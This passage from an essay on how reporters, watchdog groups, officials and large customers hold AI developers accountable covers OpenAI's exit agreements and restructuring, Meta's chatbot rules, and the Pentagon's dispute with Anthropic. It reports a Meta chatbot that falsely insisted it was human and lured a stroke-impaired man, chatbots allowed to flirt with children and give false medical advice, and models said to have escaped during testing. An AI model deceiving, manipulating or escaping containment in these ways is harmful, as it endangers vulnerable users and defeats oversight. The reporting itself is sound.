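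Almost none of this money reached the Post. If each new subscriber brought in $100 of profit a year, the paper would have needed 4,870 of them to recover its costs within a year. People who avoided being shot could not have known that they had a reason to subscribe. Hamilton also told ProMarket about a Los Angeles television station that exposed poor hygiene in restaurants. The county made restaurants display their inspection grades, and hospital admissions for stomach illness fell, but nobody thanked the station.

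Rivals can also repeat a story for free, since copyright protects its wording but not the facts. The outlet's B is therefore tiny compared with the public's, and the outlet will investigate only if s is large. Poynter (2016) reported Hamilton's view that the market provides too little investigative reporting. He added that such work can still be good business because it sets an outlet apart from others selling the same daily news. Reporters also care about prestige and exposing wrongdoing.

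### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from even admitting that the agreement existed. In a passage that the programmer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog that day, Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For many, these shares were probably worth millions of dollars.

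Employees are among the few people who know how carefully a developer tests its models, so an agreement like this silences some of the best monitors. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and would pay $50,000 to be free to speak. She thinks that giving a reporter her documents has a 20 percent chance of making OpenAI change the terms, so her expected gain is $10,000. If there is a 5 percent chance that OpenAI identifies her and cancels her shares, her expected loss is $100,000, and she keeps quiet. If the reporter can reduce that chance to 0.1 percent, her expected loss falls to $2,000, and talking becomes worthwhile. Protecting sources is therefore one of the main ways reporters lower c for insiders.

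Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling vested equity, but said he hadn't known about it and was genuinely embarrassed.

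Piper then published a second story, based on documents from former employees, that made Altman's explanation harder to accept. Senior executives had signed a termination letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release if she wanted to keep her vested shares. Other documents, including some with Altman's signature, gave the company broad power over employees' equity. About a week after the first story, OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the ban on criticism.

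Piper's reporting worked without a senator or a regulator because OpenAI's own staff had power over the company. They received much of their pay in shares, so each had a great deal to lose under the old terms, and they were reportedly furious. OpenAI could not easily replace its researchers if they left for a competitor. The staff were concentrated monitors, and Piper gave them the information they had lacked.

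Free copying probably helped too. Futurism retold the story with long quotations from Vox, which may have drawn away some of Vox's readers and reduced its reward for the reporting. But each retelling also made the story harder for OpenAI to ignore, so the reporting was more likely to succeed.

The change required little of OpenAI, which gave up a threat that, by Altman's account, it had never carried out. Outsiders couldn't check whether every former employee had received the memo, because anyone OpenAI had left out would still have been forbidden to say so. The story also didn't change how OpenAI tested its models. Its most useful effect may be that the next employee who sees something dangerous can speak up without putting her savings at risk in the same way.

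### Meta's rules for its chatbots

Reuters's story also began with a leaked document. Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" was more than 200 pages long and defined which answers the staff and contractors training its chatbots should treat as acceptable. According to the document, Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, but forbade them to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable.

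The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. That behaviour could have been a software fault, but a written rule showed that people had considered such conversations and approved them. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but that it is another matter for people to adopt guidelines that authorise grooming.

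Reuters published a second story the same day, about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man whose mind had been impaired since a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" flirted with him, repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died three days later. His family gave Reuters the transcripts to warn other people, so for them s was high enough even with no prospect that Meta would change.

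Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. It did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it refused to provide the revised document, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The public therefore had to rely on the company's account of what the new rules allowed.

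Later reporting by the same team gives a rare indication of how much more influence a reporter has than a user. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints their stories about fraudulent advertising and other scams on Meta's platforms. According to a 2023 document, Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent. When Reuters told Meta about two advertisers that Meta's own staff had singled out more than six months earlier, the company took down both accounts. Two accounts are a tiny sample, and scam messages may be harder to judge than advertisements, but the difference in treatment is large.

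The documents also suggest why a reporter might need a regulator's help. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements but earned about $7 billion a year from those with clear signs of fraud. According to a November 2024 document, its leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Meta's spokesman denied that this was company policy. If the document is accurate, a story that makes an official likely to act would influence Meta more than one that only embarrasses it.

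### From the story to officials

Officials responded to the chatbot story within days. Senator Josh Hawley, who later investigated OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, opened an inquiry the next day as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on crime. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), he ordered Meta to preserve its records and asked for every draft of the rules, reports of incidents involving minors, and documents showing who made each decision. The same day, Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, according to PPC Land. Three days later, the attorney general of Texas began investigating Meta and another chatbot company.

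On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. 404 Media reported that their letter cited work by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. The letter warned that companies that knowingly harmed children would "answer for it".

These officials had good reasons to act, according to the monitoring test. Reuters had already paid for the investigation, which made c low. They could gain publicity by defending children, which made s high, and they could threaten Meta with a lawsuit. A reporter doesn't need to know in advance which official will respond. If five officials each had a 10 percent chance of forcing a change, and their decisions were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Real officials copy one another, so the true figure would be lower, but one published story still reaches all of them.

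At the end of August 2025, Meta began training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm with them, according to Reuters' *Meta curbs AI flirty chats, self-harm talk with teens* (2025). A spokeswoman admitted that the earlier rules had been inadequate and called the new ones "interim changes" (The Decoder, 2025). In October, Meta announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, though not its main assistant (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, it said it would stop teenagers from using the characters until a new version was ready.

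It is hard to say how much of this was due to Reuters. Meta credited Reuters's questions for the first deletions. But Associated Press' *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that the January announcement came a week before Meta was due in court in another case about young users. New Mexico's attorney general was also about to take Meta to trial. By then, trial preparations may have influenced the company more than a story from the previous summer.

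*Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta began letting parents see the topics of their children's conversations with its AI app, but not the conversations themselves. This lowers c for parents, who have a much larger B than most people. They still depend on Meta's description of what their children discussed.

### Who pays for the reporting

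Reuters partly avoids the problem of free copying because it sells its stories to other news organisations. Global News, a Canadian broadcaster, ran the chatbot report almost word for word, which is how news agencies are meant to work. If 1,000 clients each contributed $500, they would more than cover the cost of Hamilton's Washington Post example. The Meta reporting also won Horwitz and Tham a Pulitzer Prize. Its prestige is worth more than the $15,000 award, which would pay for only 3 percent of such an investigation.

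Vox publishes much of its work for free and relies on advertising, members and grants. Its Future Perfect section, where Piper worked, began in 2018 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Other foundations pay for reporters directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, trains journalists to cover AI and pays for some of them to work in established newsrooms, which lowers c for those newsrooms.

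Donors can solve the free-rider problem because they don't need readers to pay, but they may stop giving or prefer some subjects to others. The Nation's *Who Will Fund Investigative Reporting in the Age of Trump?*, written during Trump's first term, expected donors to keep supporting prominent investigations but doubted that they would pay for local ones. AI companies are prominent, so donors may fund more reporting on them than on a school district that buys a faulty AI product.

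The more serious charge is that donors with strong opinions about AI shape the coverage. Tarbell has received money from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which also funds a lot of work on catastrophic AI risk. Critics suspect that reporters paid this way will exaggerate those risks or look for scandals at AI companies. Vox has a different conflict of interest. It has disclosed that a foundation supporting Future Perfect belongs to an early investor in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

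Tarbell and Vox both reply that funders have no say over what journalists write. That answers the accusation that donors interfere with individual stories, but donors can still influence which subjects get covered. If a donor pays for ten reporters to cover AI and none to cover pesticides, readers will learn more about AI scandals than pesticide scandals, even if pesticides are more dangerous. This kind of bias is more plausible than interference and much harder to detect. I don't think it casts much doubt on either investigation, because OpenAI apologised for its exit documents and Meta confirmed that its rules were genuine.

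AI companies also pay publishers, and a publisher that earns money from a developer may be reluctant to offend it. Vox Media announced a deal to license its articles to OpenAI on 29 May 2024, 12 days after Piper's first story. Reuters had agreed in October 2024 to let Meta's chatbot use its news in answers, so it was selling to Meta while investigating it. Neither deal stopped these investigations, but readers would not hear about a story that an editor had dropped to protect a deal.

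Copyright suits create the opposite incentive. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. A newspaper that is suing a company might welcome damaging stories about it, but might also be more cautious than usual, since the company's lawyers could use a careless story against the newspaper. Publishers usually disclose these deals and lawsuits when they cover the companies involved. This lets readers discount a story, but few can judge by how much.

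### What reporters cannot do

A reporter can try out a public chatbot, but can't normally test a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off. A few disturbing conversations don't show how often the problem occurs. She would need the developer's records or a large programme of tests to find out, and few newsrooms have the money or expertise for that.

A reporter also cannot make a company hand over documents. Piper and Horwitz could report on what insiders chose to give them, but New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta and obtained employees' emails and messages through legal discovery, which requires each side to give the other relevant evidence. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported his allegation that Mark Zuckerberg had let minors use chatbot companions despite warnings from safety staff. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg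 was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quoted an employee who wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls. The messages also showed that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively, but a jury later found that the company had broken consumer protection law.

Dependence on leaks also affects which risks the public hears about. Anyone can see what is wrong with a rule that lets a chatbot romance a child. A leaked test result showing that a model is slightly better at helping someone make a virus could matter far more, but it would need pages of explanation, and an editor might reasonably doubt that many people would read them.

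Finally, reporters move on to other stories. Horwitz kept covering Meta for months, but his next big stories were about fraudulent advertising, and few outlets can keep a reporter on one company for even that long. Newsrooms that need readers also have reason to drop a subject when public attention fades. By contrast, when Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit by American states, it also accepted an independent auditor. Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reported that the auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and may contact the states' attorneys general.

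The chatbot story had little to do with the settlement. The states sued in 2023 over features that they said addicted children to Facebook and Instagram, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). But unlike a reporter, the auditor can ask for the revised rules, check whether Meta follows them, and come back the next year whether or not anyone is still reading about it.

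## Watchdog groups and the restructuring of OpenAI

Advocacy groups can keep working on a subject after most reporters have stopped covering it. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit parent's control of the company. A few small groups campaigned against it for most of the next year, largely by writing to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In October 2025, both officials let OpenAI restructure, but only after it agreed that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and could stop the release of a dangerous model.

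Olson's argument makes it puzzling that such groups exist, since nearly everyone who gains from their work can do so without paying for it.

### Who pays for a watchdog

In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1983) investigated the puzzle by asking 564 associations concerned with national policy where their money came from. These included 117 "citizen groups" that people could join whatever their occupation. Of the citizen groups, 89 percent had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 percent of groups whose members worked mainly in profit-making businesses.

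Olson expected large groups to attract members with selective incentives, as the American Association of Retired Persons did. It and its sister group for teachers grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979, largely by offering insurance, tours and discounts. But Walker found that only about 15 percent of citizen groups offered insurance, and that commissions and personal services brought in about 1 percent of their revenue. Dues, publications and conferences supplied 47 percent, and patrons (outside individuals, foundations, government agencies and other associations) supplied 43 percent.

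The survey covered only groups that had survived, so it can't show how many failed because they had no patron. Walker did describe one case, Students for a Democratic Society, a radical group of the 1960s that got most of its income from a car workers' union. Its central organisation fell apart almost as soon as the union stopped paying.

In the monitoring test (pB + s > c), a patron pays c. Suppose a group with three staff costs $600,000 a year, and its work is worth $2 to each of a million people. No individual would pay $600,000 to gain $2, but a foundation that cares about the whole $2 million would. Salaries raise s enough for the staff to read documents that no volunteer would finish. But a salary gives them no power over a developer, so they need to persuade someone who has it.

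### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap on investors' returns. Investors wanted the caps removed. When they invested $6.6 billion in late 2024, they required that the money become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more ordinary business, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

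Under the December plan, the subsidiary would have become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and turned to charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI's charitable mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. That makes everyone a beneficiary, but hardly anyone has enough at stake to enforce the mission. State law leaves enforcement to attorneys general, who therefore have a far better chance of changing the outcome than any citizen does.

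On 9 April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy compared the dispute to earlier fights over nonprofit conversions in California's health care sector. Later that month a second campaign, Not For Private Gain, sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One of its organisers, Page Hedley, had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. Twelve other former employees filed a brief in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, had brought to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

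OpenAI changed its plan on 5 May and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It still intended to remove the profit caps and did not concede that its critics were right. Ten days later, in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

### What the attorneys general obtained

The terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a similar Delaware document. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares these terms with the first plan and lists what the campaigners failed to get.

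| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 | Remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit has a minority shareholder's powers | Nonprofit appoints directors and can halt releases | Nearly all directors sit on both boards |
| Mission | Directors balance it against profit, at best | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions | Profit can come first elsewhere, as in lobbying |
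| AGI | Nonprofit has no right to govern it | No right beyond its general powers | OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit |
| Money | Stake reportedly worth $30 billion | 26 percent stake, worth $130 billion | Nonprofit loses all profits above the caps |

OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its mission, make senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before weakening the nonprofit's rights. If Bonta hires experts to review such a change, OpenAI pays for them, which lowers his costs.

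The campaigners called the result "a substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. They also caught details in the documents that a summary would miss. Not For Private Gain found in the company's certificate of incorporation that shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. A director who puts safety ahead of profit therefore risks being removed by investors. State AG Report, a legal newsletter, wrote that the nonprofit had exclusive authority to appoint and remove directors.

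Part of the increase in the value of the nonprofit's stake came from OpenAI's rising value rather than from a larger share. The $30 billion figure came from a press report in January 2025, when estimates of OpenAI's value ranged from $157 billion to $340 billion, so it represented 9 to 19 percent of the company. By October OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, and the same percentages would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The larger share therefore added about $35 billion to $85 billion.

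### How much the groups contributed

The official inquiries began before the April petition, so the groups did not start them. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said his office had investigated for a year and a half. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review of more than a year.

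The groups may still have influenced what the officials asked for. OpenAI said it decided to keep nonprofit control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. That is some evidence that the groups had influence, but OpenAI would much rather credit civic leaders than Musk.

Musk was putting pressure on OpenAI in early 2025. In February, while he was trying to buy control of the company, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving its nonprofit special voting rights to fend him off. OpenAI may therefore have had its own reasons to strengthen the nonprofit before the petition arrived. In March, a federal judge refused to block the conversion but offered Musk an early trial because of "the public interest at stake", as Fortune (2025) reported. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, without deciding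 whether he was right (Fortune (2026)), but OpenAI could not have counted on that outcome a year earlier.

Investors wanted fewer restrictions, but they may have accidentally helped the attorneys general. Billions of dollars depended on the conversion, so OpenAI had good reason to accept conditions rather than risk a long court fight. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the settlement.

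The attorneys general were probably decisive, because they alone could both threaten to block the deal and write its terms. The watchdog groups more likely affected the details. Comparing drafts of the officials' demands from before and after April 2025 would show how much. If the campaigns raised the nonprofit's chance of getting the larger stake by even 1 percentage point, that was worth at least $350 million to the public, provided the nonprofit spends the money well.

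### The subpoenas

In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI for documents. Calvin was the general counsel of Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had criticised the restructuring and worked on California's SB 53. According to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill.

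Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog The Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma. He said it effectively required a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring. At least seven nonprofits reported receiving subpoenas, according to The Verge's report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

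OpenAI said it subpoenaed Encode because of Musk's lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. According to The Decoder, Kwon also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. The Decoder also reported that one of OpenAI's lawyers accused the critics of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

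The question of funding is fair, because a group that depended on a competitor might watch OpenAI closely and ignore the competitor. Musk had given $10 million to one of the subpoenaed groups, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015. But concern about funding doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Encode and Johnston said Musk did not fund them, and Johnston said he would have answered if OpenAI had simply asked. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

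Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena raises c, the cost of a campaign. Suppose a patron thinks a campaign has a 1 percent chance of winning a change that she values at $20 million, so she should pay up to $200,000 for it. She will fund the campaign if it costs $150,000, but not if a subpoena adds $60,000 in legal fees and lost time. For a company worth $500 billion, spending the same amount on its own lawyers would be negligible. Encode had free legal help, which saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, but a group without such help might have given in or kept quiet.

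The demand for names may do more lasting damage because it also raises c for other people. Former employees, whom OpenAI had released from its exit agreements only a year earlier, might hesitate to talk to a group whose emails could reach the company's lawyers.

The tactic also brought OpenAI bad publicity. Calvin waited until SB 53 had become law, then described the subpoena in posts that spread widely. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and said he was possibly risking his career by doing so. The publicity may have brought Encode new supporters. An unknown group would have been less able to embarrass OpenAI over a subpoena.

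### Staff, money and documents

Encode and The Midas Project are much smaller than OpenAI, which has thousands of employees. They manage partly by sharing work. In June 2025, The Midas Project and another group, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of court filings, leaked documents and press reports about the company's leadership and governance. Not For Private Gain could then cite this collection, rather than repeat the research, when questioning whether some of OpenAI's "independent" directors had business ties that could bias them.

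Nonprofits in the United States have to file tax forms that anyone can read. A scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed that the mission statement in OpenAI's form no longer included the word "safely". However, the settlement binds OpenAI to the mission in its certificate of incorporation, so the omission may matter less than it seems.

OpenAI has kept more important documents secret. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its powers depend partly on a board document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI also hasn't said how many extra shares the nonprofit will receive if the company's share price rises tenfold within 15 years. Those shares could give the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution, but outsiders can't tell how strong that reason is. Only a court or an official can force OpenAI to hand over documents, so a larger budget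 wouldn't solve this problem for watchdog groups.

OpenAI's foundation is also becoming an important funder of nonprofits. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The average grant, about $195,000, might pay for one more employee at a group of Encode's size. The money went to work such as job training and AI literacy, not to watchdogs. But charities that hope for a grant have a reason not to join the next petition, and the April coalition included similar charities.

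### Whether donors choose the risks

Patrons can influence which dangers watchdogs study, just as donors can influence which subjects reporters cover. Walker concluded that the mix of interest groups in the United States depends largely on who is willing to fund them. Among groups that received government money, 46 percent wanted the government to do more, compared with 21 percent of groups that received none. Patrons may have picked groups that already agreed with them, or groups may have adjusted their views to suit their patrons.

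Critics say that AI watchdogs depend on a few wealthy donors who worry about catastrophe. A group that studied faulty welfare software might find it harder to raise money, even if the software were already hurting people. Members of the public have no vote on how a foundation spends its money, and because they haven't donated to the watchdogs themselves, they have no support to withdraw.

Defenders can reply that most of these groups would not exist without patrons, leaving nobody to watch either danger. In the OpenAI case, donors with different concerns also supported the same cause. Not For Private Gain concentrated on safety and AGI, while many in the April coalition cared more about keeping charitable money for public use. But the reply works only where interests overlap, as they did on nonprofit control, and it offers little to people harmed by welfare software.

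In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board proposed a fund that the whole industry would pay into, so that no watchdog relied on one company. A compulsory levy would solve the free-rider problem much as taxes do for defence. But someone would still have to choose which groups received the money, and companies would have good reason to lobby over that choice.

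### Checking the settlement in 2026

At least one group of outsiders has checked whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website marking the settlement's first anniversary in October 2026, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI appointed Christiano in September, about six weeks before the deadline for having a second director who is not on the company's board.

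The website dismissed Christiano's appointment as a bare minimum, which seems ungenerous, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise. But it may also have been too generous, because the appointment may not have met the terms of the settlement, which requires that "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, appointing Christiano did not meet this requirement, and one of the people on both boards had to leave the company's board.

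The groups can't ask a court to settle this under the agreement, because only OpenAI and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, are parties to it. The groups can raise concerns and hope that Bonta responds.

By mid-November 2026, Bonta had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Unlike the senators' letters and the White House accord, the suit could lead to a penalty. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that were never charities, so Bonta could probably have sued without the settlement.

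The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. It also notes that OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If that is true, the quarterly meetings could not have warned Bonta in time. Blocking a release would not have helped either, because the models escaped during testing. The safety committee can also review how OpenAI develops its models, so it might have demanded better containment. The committee's decisions are not public, so the watchdogs and the people who rely on them cannot tell whether it did.

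## Large customers: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and corporate purchasing

A large customer can refuse to sign a contract unless an AI developer accepts its conditions, while the groups that wanted conditions on OpenAI's restructuring had to persuade an attorney general to impose them. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its position as a customer to demand that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to stop federal agencies and military contractors from doing business with it.

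Banks and other companies more often ask suppliers for tighter security, but mainly where their own losses are at stake.

### What a large buyer can do

In the monitoring test (pB + s > c), a large buyer has a high B, because a faulty model could expose millions of its records or stop its staff from working. It already employs lawyers and security engineers, so c is small compared with the value of the contract. Its p depends on what the supplier would lose by refusing. If a bank spends $30 million a year with a developer and asks for a change that costs $1 million, the developer will probably agree. If the change costs $100 million, the bank will need other customers to ask for it too.

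| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Due-diligence questionnaire | Supplier answers questions about security, data and testing before the buyer signs | Supplier describes its own work |
| Audit right | Buyer or its auditor may inspect the supplier's records and controls | Inspections are expensive, so buyers may settle for a standard report |
| Incident-notice clause | Supplier must report a breach within a fixed time | Supplier has to notice the breach first |
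| Indemnity | Supplier pays if someone sues the buyer over the product | Contracts cap the amount and exclude some claims |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Outside auditor checks how a company manages AI risks | It covers procedures, not the safety of a model |
| Several suppliers | Buyer keeps a second model ready | It costs more, and both models may have the same flaw |

A supplier's answer to a buyer's questionnaire can be worth more than a public promise, because the buyer can make it part of the contract and sue if it proves false. An indemnity shifts a loss to the supplier, who can often prevent the problem more cheaply than the buyer can detect it. A buyer with a second supplier can also credibly threaten to leave.

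ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is a form of delegated monitoring, since one audit can serve every buyer. But two companies with the same certificate may accept very different levels of risk, and the auditor's fee comes from the company it audits.

### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon was already a careful customer. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing the company for top-secret work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

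Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public, and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, so the Pentagon had already got much of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining.

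Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended the remaining limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, but that current models were too unreliable for them and would endanger soldiers and civilians.

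Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations, and that decisions about those operations belonged to the president and the American people. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank aligned with Trump, argued more practically in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Both arguments are serious, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a model that refuses a task during an operation could lead to deaths.

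However, the limits were only contract terms, so they gave Anthropic less control than the word "veto" suggests. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked Claude to do. It would have had to trust its customer, much as ordinary users have to trust a developer's promises about their data.

### The ultimatum

Before Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, an official told Axios that the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price", Scientific American reported. At the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems.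 Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The later formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only their use of Claude in work for the department.

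OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, which set off the consumer boycott of ChatGPT. Sam Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted use for "all lawful purposes", so its limits relied heavily on existing law and policy. It later added more explicit wording on surveillance. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he later apologised for the memo's tone.

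An ordinary customer can only threaten to stop its own purchases, which for the Pentagon were worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. The Pentagon had this extra leverage because it could stop others from buying, which no bank can do, but Anthropic still did not give up the two limits.

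### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first.

Lin relied mainly on the government's own record. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings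 people can't fully inspect. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges said Anthropic's motives didn't matter under this law, so they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals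 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it on department work, but other agencies may still buy it. The fate of the original agreement is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but in the California case the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

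On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets do not seem to have reported a decision by early December.

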